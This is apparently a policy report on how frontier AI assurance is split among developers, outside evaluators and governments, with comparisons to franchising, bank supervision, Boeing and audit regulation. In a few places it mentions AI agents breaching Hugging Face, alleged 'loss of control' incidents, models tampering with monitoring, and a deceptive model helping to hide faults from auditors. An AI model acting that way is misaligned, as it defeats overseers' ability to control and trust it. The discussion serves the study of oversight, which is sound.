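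Government licensing is a weaker version of the same idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on the big developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". That seems right, but Gujarat's auditors held government certificates while filing false reports. A licensing body for AI evaluators would need to repeat some of their work or check for leniency in other ways, and be willing to withdraw licences.

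In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie described philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that donors can now pay for a substantial evaluator, although such a large increase also shows how unpredictable the money is. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. According to AFP, METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This does not fully answer the criticism, since a donor could own shares in a developer without working there. METR could reassure more people by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

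Public money would free evaluators from having to please developers or donors, but it would make them answerable to governments that may want their own AI companies to succeed. An institute that published an alarming report might struggle to get its budget renewed. Multi-year funding would reduce this pressure but would not stop a government from closing the institute.

A ban on other business would directly address the conflict at Accenture. But it could shrink an already small supply of evaluators by excluding some large firms that can recruit and train people quickly. If developers kept paying for evaluations, a specialist with no other income would also be more dependent on their fees. The ban therefore works best with pooled or public money, or with evaluators that have many clients outside AI.

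### Dependence on access

Even with these remedies, an evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. METR approved the final text.

On 16 November, OpenAI agreed its first embedded assessments with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms show how much a developer can control without paying anyone to be lenient. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce has only six weeks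 and cannot tell the public about its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The developer can also influence who does the checking. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Both thezvi and Mother Jones conclude that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible evaluators. That seems fair, since no law required OpenAI to sign them.

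Employees may be less willing to help outside evaluators after an earlier dispute. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, changing who pays the evaluator would not make other employees feel safer.

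Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, who could arrive at a plant unannounced and take their own readings, AI evaluators need the developer to give them accounts and a working version of the model first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power, and that the law should change this by requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be. The Illinois audit law does part of this, but it lets the developer choose the auditor.

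## Have mixed arrangements lasted in other industries?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluation only in the autumn of 2026, so their record is too short to show whether they will keep combining in-house, outside and government checks. Other industries have used mixed arrangements for decades. Economists have the best long-run data on franchise chains, which own some of their outlets and license the rest to independent owners. There is less numerical data on banking, aircraft manufacturing and company accounts, but they are closer to AI assurance because the parties involved divide the work of checking.

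### The case that mixes are temporary

Alfred Oxenfeldt and Anthony Kelly made the best-known version of this argument in 1969. A young chain wants to open many outlets quickly, but it lacks money, trained managers and knowledge of distant towns. Franchisees supply these. They pay the chain a fee and typically buy the equipment, and often the building and land. As Lafontaine and Kaufmann (1994) explain in *The Evolution of Ownership Patterns in Franchise Systems*, a chain that succeeds can raise its own money and train its own managers, so it should buy outlets back until franchisees keep only those in remote places or with few customers. Parker (1972), in *Contractual Market Expansion*, thought that Oxenfeldt and Kelly were arguing "somewhat tongue in cheek", but other researchers went on testing the idea for decades.

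*Dual Distribution in Franchising* (Gallini and Lutz, 1991) considers a different problem, which is that a franchisor that has researched a new product knows better than any prospective franchisee how well it will sell, and has a reason to exaggerate. If the franchisor runs some outlets itself, it also loses money when the product fails, so franchisees have more reason to believe its claims. According to Raynaud and colleagues, this implies that once a chain's brand has a good reputation, the chain no longer needs to prove itself and can sell its outlets to franchisees, who have stronger incentives to run them well.

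The two arguments lead to opposite outcomes for a chain, full ownership or almost none, but if they apply to AI developers, both imply less outside work. A developer that uses SecureBio because it is short of biologists could stop once it had hired enough, and one that invites evaluators in to show confidence in its models could stop once customers trusted it anyway.

A firm that mixes forms as an experiment would also stop once it knew which form suited it. But Ménard (2013), in *Plural Forms of Organization*, names complexity and strategic behaviour as causes of mixing too, and neither has to fade as a firm gains experience. A firm might also never finish learning in a field where the product changes every few months.

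Some firms look mixed only because they are halfway through a change. A manufacturer that wants to replace its own factory with supply contracts first has to find a buyer for the factory at a fair price, and until then it uses both the factory and contracts.

### What franchise chains actually did

Lafontaine and Kaufmann surveyed American franchisors to see whether they were moving towards owning more of their outlets or fewer. If Oxenfeldt and Kelly were right, franchisors should want to own nearly all their outlets, and more than they already owned, because buying outlets back takes time. If franchisees run outlets better because they keep the profit, franchisors should want to own hardly any. Of 603 questionnaires sent out, 130 produced usable replies, from firms that owned an average of 17.8% of their outlets. The results mostly supported the incentive argument, but they also supported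 a modified version of Oxenfeldt and Kelly's theory that allows for benefits from having both company-owned and franchised outlets. The survey relied on franchisors' memories, and the chains that replied were large, with an average of 315 outlets compared with 150 in the industry.

Following the same firms over time is a better test. Lafontaine and Shaw (2005) did this in *Targeting Managerial Control* and found that experienced franchisors keep a stable share of company-owned outlets. According to LaPlante (2005), they examined more than 1,000 franchisors, and the share typically settled within the first decade of franchising. Shaw attributes this to firms choosing a target share and sticking to it. A chain with a 20% target that grew from 100 outlets to 300 would go from owning 20 to owning 60, so it would keep opening both company-owned and franchised outlets.

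The target varied a great deal between firms. Firms with valuable brands, which Lafontaine and Shaw measured partly by advertising spending, owned more of their outlets. A stable mix therefore doesn't imply one correct mix, or even a narrow range of them.

Combs and Ketchen (2003) pooled 140 tests of 10 hypotheses from 44 studies of franchising. Raynaud and colleagues report that this analysis supported neither the prediction that chains would buy back their franchised outlets nor the prediction that they would sell all their outlets. They also cite an earlier study in which Lafontaine found no support for the signalling explanation. She argued that, in the long run, a chain has cheaper ways to show that its business is profitable than owning restaurants.

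Lafontaine and Kaufmann drew their sample from the members of a franchising association. A chain that had bought back every outlet would no longer be a franchisor and would probably have left the association, so the survey could miss the firms for which Oxenfeldt and Kelly were right. Any study that looks only at current franchisors has the same problem. The data are good evidence that chains which keep franchising do not move steadily towards one form, but weaker evidence of how many chains give up franchising altogether.

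Firms can also keep a mix after their reasons for it change. Lafontaine and Kaufmann cite a 1976 study in which the early attractions of franchising, such as access to capital, mattered less to mature chains. They suggest that managers discover other benefits over time. Running some outlets gives head office first-hand experience and credibility with franchisees, and franchisees challenge decisions that employees might accept without comment. An AI developer might similarly bring in evaluators to reassure customers and keep them because they find faults.

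At least one study of another industry reaches the opposite conclusion. *Plural Forms in Brazil's Automobile Fuel Distribution Sector* argues that the mixed arrangements between fuel distributors and petrol stations in São Paulo state are transitory. Deregulation had allowed distributors to use these arrangements, and they did so to secure business partners and grow, but did not become more efficient. AI developers are in a similar situation, as they are also competing hard for position under rules that are still changing.

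Franchising is an imperfect guide to assurance for several other reasons. A franchisee has no duty to tell customers about problems at head office, whereas an evaluator's value to outsiders depends on reporting problems at the developer. A chain can see every outlet's sales and adjust its mix of company-owned and franchised restaurants one at a time. A developer can't observe the catastrophes that an evaluator prevented, and it has so few evaluators that dropping one may end all outside work on a subject. Franchisors with valuable brands also keep more control to protect them. An AI developer that did the same would let outsiders publish less as its reputation became more valuable.

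### Banks' risk models and resident examiners

Banks have to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Regulators want banks to have plenty of it, but bankers usually consider it expensive. Early international rules used crude formulas to set the amount. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading. In 2004 it extended the idea to loans, letting banks with approved models estimate for themselves how likely their borrowers were to default.

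Supervisors had to approve each trading model, but they also had a simple way to check it afterwards. The model estimated a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days in a 250-day year. If the bank exceeded the estimate no more than four times in that year, its capital requirement was 3 times the estimate. If it did so ten or more times, the requirement rose to 4 times the estimate. A supervisor could therefore spot a bad model by counting, without understanding how it worked. AI assurance has no comparable test for catastrophic risk, because the test would require waiting for catastrophes to happen.

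American regulators also stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to them, but the examiners had much more power. They worked for the government, could demand records by law, and didn't need the bank's permission to tell their superiors what they found. Banks paid for one of the main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), through compulsory fees but didn't choose their examiners.

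Banks did have some choice of regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, left the OCC's supervision by converting its bank into a savings institution. This put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was also funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Because a firm could take its fees to another agency, regulators had a reason to please the firms, even though the fees were compulsory and the examiners worked for the government.

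The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a programme closer to today's arrangements in AI. From 2004 it allowed five big investment banks to calculate their capital with their own models if they volunteered for supervision of the whole group. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to banks to avoid failing, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had shown voluntary regulation did not work.

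Many of the banks' models had relied on data from calm years, in which house prices rose and supposedly safe mortgage investments held their value. Examiners at the banks had not corrected this. David Beim, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision in 2009, found that its staff were too deferential to banks. One person he interviewed had seen examiners start to adopt a bank's point of view within three weeks of arriving, and METR's team at Anthropic will stay much longer than that.

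After the crisis, regulators kept the models but relied on them less. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested whether the 19 largest American bank groups could survive a deeper recession, and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Congress made such tests a permanent requirement in 2010, in a law that also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Fed built its own models, and the banks also had to run their own tests.

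In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. Suppose the formula gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base its capital requirement, and the bank's model gives $60 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion. It still benefits from having its own model, but a more optimistic model wouldn't lower the figure any further.

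The new arrangement has also failed at times. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the reported risk of one trading portfolio, which then lost more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted information about the portfolio from routine reports to the OCC, even though the OCC had dozens of examiners at the bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the problems, but the Fed had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

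### Boeing employees who act for the government

In the United States, an aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of the work for both to people who work for manufacturers, because it could not employ enough engineers to check every component itself. Boeing has had a permanent unit for this work since 2009. The FAA (2026) describes it as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Its members are Boeing employees who act for an outside authority, which is roughly the reverse of an embedded evaluator's position.

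By the time Boeing designed the 737 MAX, the balance had moved far towards the company. The unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. The new aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. After false sensor readings, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two airliners, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (ch-aviation, 2026).

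A House committee found several cases in which Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on to the FAA. It also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Their formal duty was to the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act gave the FAA a say over who joins such units, banned managers from interfering with their members, and restricted the delegation of critical design features until the FAA had reviewed the assumptions behind them. The FAA had already taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. It did the same for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

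The dangerous software behind the MAX crashes was part of the plane's design, so an inspector at the end of the production line would have approved a faultlessly built MAX that contained it. The certificates were therefore not the main problem. Taking them back let the FAA show publicly that it was in charge, but the 2020 law dealt more directly with how the design had been approved. Production inspections became more relevant in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. The FAA then put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped production of the MAX.

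Boeing has since regained its old role in stages. The FAA renewed the unit's general authority for three years in May 2025. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, according to the FAA (2025). The agency later said it had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all these aircraft on 20 July 2026.

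Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible way to compare an inside checker with an outside one, and AI developers could do the same by having employees and outside evaluators take turns at the same task. But the FAA's announcement doesn't say how many faults each side found. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so the comparison shows only that its employees can inspect as well as the FAA under those conditions, not whether they will still do so after several years without incident.

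The FAA has kept a larger part in approving designs. It certified the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost ten years of review, and said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). In October it certified the MAX 10, the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA also still controls how fast Boeing can expand. In November, Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before it could start deliveries from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

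### Arthur Andersen and Sarbanes-Oxley

Large companies have external auditors from an accounting firm, who give investors an opinion on the accounts, and internal auditors, who check the company's controls for its management and board. In the 1990s the big accounting firms began offering to do both jobs. They argued that somebody who already knew a client's books could do the internal work better and more cheaply. Critics replied that the firm's external auditors would be assessing their colleagues' work, and that the firm would find it harder to upset a client that paid it for both jobs.

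Arthur Andersen was Enron's external auditor and took over much of its internal audit during the 1990s. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The SEC had proposed banning external auditors from taking on their clients' internal audit, but accounting firms fought this. A compromise rule in November 2000 instead allowed an external auditor to do up to 40% of the internal audit work on financial controls at a company with more than $200 million in assets.

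Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and hidden debts. Andersen had approved the accounts, and its staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as the investigation of the company progressed. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. It gave up its audit business that summer, before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

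Andersen's behaviour fits poorly with DeAngelo's theory that auditors with many clients will be more independent. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of over $9 billion, so the firm as a whole should have been willing to lose it. But Enron was a very important client for the partners in the Houston office. Large evaluators of AI models could have the same weakness, since the team that works with a developer may depend on that developer far more than the team's parent company does.

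Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act banned external auditors from doing internal audit for the companies they audit, required the board's audit committee to hire and oversee the external auditor, and created a regulator to inspect accounting firms. Companies could still have their own internal auditors or hire another accounting firm for the work. The New York Stock Exchange soon required every listed company to have an internal audit function, which led some companies to do more checking in-house than before.

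The WorldCom fraud, which came to light shortly before the law passed, suggests why. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that managers had misclassified $3.8 billion of costs to make profits look larger. Andersen was WorldCom's external auditor too and had missed it. Cooper's team had access to the accounting system and kept investigating after a senior executive asked them to delay. An outside firm without staff on site might never have found the misclassified costs.

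It is less clear that combining the two jobs caused worse audits in general. Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012), in *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that before the ban, companies that gave internal audit work to their external auditor had lower accounting risk than those that kept it in-house or gave it to another provider. Companies chose their own arrangements, so better-run companies may have preferred this one. Still, the study is a reason not to treat Enron as typical. Congress may have given up some useful sharing of knowledge to get auditors whose independence investors could trust.

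Regulators later allowed some of that sharing again. Sarbanes-Oxley required managers to assess their financial controls and external auditors to check the assessment, so two sets of people often tested the same controls. Companies complained about the expense. In 2007 the new audit regulator gave external auditors more freedom to rely on tests by competent and objective internal auditors. The external auditor remained responsible for the opinion and could not simply adopt the company's view.

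| | Bank capital | Aircraft certification | Company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work before the failure | Banks built risk models; supervisors approved them and kept examiners on site | Boeing employees made many of the checks on the FAA's behalf | Companies' own staff did internal audit, or paid an accounting firm, sometimes the one that audited their accounts |
| What had moved the balance | Rules that let banks use their own models | FAA staffing and pressure for faster approvals | Accounting firms' search for new business |
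| What changed afterwards | Government stress tests and limits on what models can save | FAA review of critical design work; years without power to issue some certificates | A ban on one firm doing both jobs for a client; inspections of auditors |
| What ended | The SEC's voluntary programme and the Office of Thrift Supervision | Nothing permanently | Internal audit by a company's external auditor |
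| Did a mix survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the jobs separated |

### Did failure end the mix?

Failures did not end mixing in any of these industries, since no single party took over the whole job. Governments instead changed who could do which task, added a second check, or took back a task for some years. The arrangements that disappeared gave a checker an obvious reason to be lenient, as when an auditor sold internal audit to its client or banks could leave their supervisor.

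The amount of work probably explains much of this. An FAA office of 45 people could not absorb the work of 1,500 Boeing employees, and bank supervisors could not build and maintain every model at every bank. In the cost model by Puranam and colleagues, this corresponds to outside work whose cost rises steeply as its share grows. A mix can therefore survive a disaster because nobody has the staff to replace it, even if it did not work well. Frontier AI evaluators are even scarcer than aviation engineers, which suggests that governments would also struggle to take over testing after an AI disaster.

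The balance also moved back towards the companies in all three industries as memories faded or compliance costs mounted. Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for the MAX after about seven years. In 2018 Congress released many medium-sized banks from running their own stress tests. Within five years of Sarbanes-Oxley, external auditors could rely more on companies' internal work. Some of this was reasonable, since emergency measures can be clumsy and regulators learn which ones are worth the expense. But the new terms were less settled than they would have seemed in 2003, 2010 or 2020.

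Three famous failures are a poor sample for judging how often mixed arrangements last. They became famous because they did great damage in industries that governments could not allow to shut down, and governments in that position have strong reasons to repair whatever arrangement they have. The sample omits mixes that were ended without a scandal. It also omits mixes that worked for decades without a major failure, so it cannot show that mixing makes failure more likely.

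English local government used a mixed arrangement for audits until 2012. The Audit Commission, a public body, arranged the audits of councils and other local bodies. Its own employees did about 70% of them and private firms did the rest, a clear example of plural sourcing. The commission also assigned the auditors, so a council could not pick a lenient one. In 2010 ministers announced that they would abolish the commission, mainly to save money and reduce central control. Private firms took over the in-house share in 2012, and the commission closed in 2015.

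Relying on private firms alone did not go well. Fees were low, few firms wanted the work, and by the September 2023 deadline only five of 467 local bodies had published audited accounts for the previous financial year. In December 2024 the government announced plans for a new Local Audit Office and said it would consider bringing back some public auditors. By then the commission's auditors had been gone for 12 years, and the government would have to recruit and train their replacements almost from scratch.

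## What would push frontier AI assurance towards a single form?

English ministers ended a mixed arrangement by abolishing one of its parts. Frontier AI assurance could lose its mix in the same way, or through many small choices by developers, evaluators and governments that all favour the same kind of checker. Developers might do nearly all the assurance work themselves, private auditors might become the standard, government inspectors might take over, or the mix might last.

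### Mostly in-house work

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comes closest to arguing for a single form of assurance. He argues that people understand AI risks too poorly to assess them as nuclear plants assess theirs, and that reaching that standard could take decades. He therefore recommends that companies develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version early and revising it as problems appear. Employees see each new model first, so they could revise the rules fastest, and an auditor who held them to a fixed standard might slow them down.

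But Karnofsky doesn't argue against outside checks. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has left open, both of which an outsider could check. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), yet his accord also encourages companies to use an outside auditor. Assurance with no outsiders at all is best treated as a theoretical possibility. It is more likely to come about through neglect than by design, because developers could keep cutting the time and access they give outsiders until the work was no longer worth doing.

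### Private audit as the standard

Private third-party auditing has a much more detailed plan behind it. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the nonprofit aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". He told Fortune that he had learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms for themselves and that nobody was forcing them to use outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

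In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

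The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from AAL-1, where the auditor mostly takes the company's word, to AAL-4, where the auditor should be able to catch a company that is trying to deceive it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
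| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing power; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
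| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Completely new methods of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

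Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and they assume that large investments begin soon when they give dates for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Suppose a developer claims that it has trained no large model in secret. An AAL-1 auditor would have to rely on the company's statement. An AAL-2 auditor could look through records of computing power but might still miss a hidden run. An AAL-3 auditor would track the company's computing power continuously, and an AAL-4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the hardware that produced the records.

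Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research had some features of AAL-2, including months of work, internal data and staff interviews, but it addressed a narrower question. The six METR staff now at Anthropic may get closer to AAL-2, but they can't reach AAL-3 on their current terms because Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture. AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and California's system for designating them may not be ready until 2028.

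A basic objection is that the science of evaluation is too weak to support audits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's coauthors, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex. The assurance levels partly address this by requiring auditors to state what they could not establish. Much of an audit also concerns records and decisions, which an auditor can check without predicting how a model will behave. The objection applies equally to tests by employees and governments, so it is a reason to trust all of them less, but not to prefer one over another.

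Audits could also turn into box-ticking, because companies will learn to pass a fixed checklist. But if auditors can do as they like, companies will look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", like the American body that inspects accounting firms. It would set general goals, let methods change and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. They don't settle what standards a company should have to meet beyond its own policies and existing law. The Illinois audit has the same gap, since a company can pass it by following a weak policy.

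Several coauthors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to give more weight to support from people who would have to pay for audits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, because a $1 million audit would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue at any company subject to the Illinois audit rule.

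Even if the plan succeeded completely, assurance would still be a mix, though private auditors would supply much more of its credibility than they do now. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements internal safety work and regulation and doesn't replace either. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing and governments to oversee them.

### Government inspection

The best argument for government inspection is that only a government can force a developer to open its records, punish it for lying and draw on classified knowledge of weapons. It also doesn't need the developer to invite it back. Unnamed critics cited by CNBC compare today's arrangements to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 probably needs government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.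 They suggest that audits at this level might one day verify cooperation on AI safety between the United States and China.

They nevertheless oppose relying mainly on governments. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. Private auditing also prevents one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. An agency that can inspect every model could favour companies that please the government or be lenient with models the government wants to use.

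None of these critics and researchers proposes that officials do all the checking, so pure government inspection is also best treated as theoretical. The comparison with medicines doesn't support it either, because drug companies run most of the trials that regulators review. In the United States, even a much larger government role looks unlikely for now, since Trump has signalled that he will let the companies police themselves.

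### A lasting mix

In September, Hinton and others, more than 100 researchers and practitioners in all, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which explicitly calls for several outside evaluators at each company. The signatories want evaluators from different organisations to cover different risks and keep full editorial control. They also want companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from employees'. By October the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Reuters.

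The case for this outcome is that different checkers make different mistakes. An employee may overlook a fault because everyone on the team shares the same assumption, an outside biologist may never see the relevant log, and a government tester may arrive too late. Readers can use disagreements between them to see where to look harder. But the letter is mainly about variety among outside evaluators, so it gives only indirect support to keeping government testers. OpenAI also says it will keep working with several independent organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though that promise doesn't cover how much they will be allowed to do.

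### A smaller share or no share

Outsiders' share of the work can fall without any loss of independent evidence. Suppose a developer runs 70 evaluations and outsiders run 30. A year later, the developer has automated its testing and runs 270, while outsiders still run 30. Their share has dropped from 30% to 10%, but readers still have 30 independent evaluations. If outsiders then ran none, 90% of the evaluations would remain, but readers would have no independent evidence.

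In the cost model of plural sourcing, a moderate change in cost alters the split between sources of assurance, and a source disappears only if mixing is no longer the cheapest option. Because frontier AI has so few evaluators, a source can also disappear from one subject while remaining in others. A developer that dropped its only outside biology testers could still truthfully say that it used outside evaluators. Even a temporary loss can be hard to reverse, as it was in English local government.

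### Leaks when one evaluator serves rivals

An evaluator who works with several developers can compare them and spread good safety practices, but could also carry trade secrets from one to another. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff might do this. The measures under discussion included the proposed bar on working inside two companies at once and having employees watch embedded teams at work. An evaluator who has seen one company solve a problem might also accidentally reveal the solution through the questions they ask a rival.

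In an invented example, an evaluator has a 1% chance per year of leaking a developer's $300 million secret for each rival it also serves. The expected loss is $3 million a year with one rival and $9 million with three. A developer that values outside review at $5 million a year would accept the evaluator if it served one rival but not if it served three. If better security cut the chance to 0.3% per rival, the expected loss with three rivals would fall to $2.7 million a year, and the developer would accept that evaluator too.

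The risk of leaks pushes developers towards in-house work or towards evaluators who serve no other client, and who would therefore depend more on the developer. Developers can instead give all outsiders less information. That protects secrets but weakens the findings, because the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can include what the company considers crucial intellectual property.

So far the fear has affected the terms on which developers allow outside work more than whether they allow it. A month after METR's team started work at Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour. Evidently neither company insisted that METR work only for it. In August 2025 the two rivals announced that they had tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI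 Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. However, they used public models, which reveal far less than training records would.

Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out a system that protects both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

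### Speed, scarce experts and automation

Frequent releases favour testing by employees, who can test a model while it is still in training. If a company releases a model every ten weeks and an outside review starting at release takes eight, the findings describe the newest model for only two weeks, and a twelve-week review would never describe it. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors could examine management and security once or twice a year and review major releases as they happen, while software could monitor models continuously for changes in behaviour. Frequent releases should therefore push model testing in-house more than they push company audits.

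Recent evidence on speed is mixed. METR finished its review of Claude Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's release. But OpenAI gave SecureBio almost four times as many working days with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, though the two models were released only a couple of months apart. This suggests that developers can make time for outside evaluators when they want to.

The shortage of experts limits how far outside assurance could expand. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks. Doing the same at five developers at once would take 12 or 13 people, more than a quarter of METR's staff of fewer than 50. Placing six people at each developer, as it did at Anthropic, would take 30, more than 60% of its staff. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation ecosystem was "not robust enough right now".

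Developers with large budgets can outbid evaluators and governments for the same experts, which increases the share of assurance done in-house. But the shortage of experts is also a reason to share them, because a specialist at SecureBio can test several companies' models, while one employed by a developer normally tests only that developer's models. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics, who have many of the necessary skills but would need some extra training. Recruiting them might ease the shortage without taking people away from developers.

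Automation could ease it too, but developers are likely to benefit first because they have the most computing power and early access to the best models. OpenAI already automates much of its red-teaming. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the AI agents used for analysis often produced work that was missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators still need people to find those errors, so automation saves less expert time than the number of pages processed would suggest.

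Automation could also make outsiders less independent. If an evaluator uses a developer's own model to examine that developer, both may miss the same faults, and a deceptive model might help to hide them. Outsiders could reduce this risk by using models from several companies. The better argument for automated auditing is that it could review information too sensitive to show to people and pass on only a summary, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Somebody independent would then have to check the summarising system.

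### Incidents, mandates and liability

Serious incidents make it harder for a company to ask people to trust its own checks. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, so the incident may not have been the only reason for them. California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's attorney general alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

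Past disasters have often increased the role of governments. The United States required medicines to be approved before sale only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. But industries sometimes ask for regulation before a disaster. Brundage and colleagues recount that aviation leaders supported a 1926 law on certification because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. A frontier developer that wanted wary businesses to buy its models might support regulation for the same reason.

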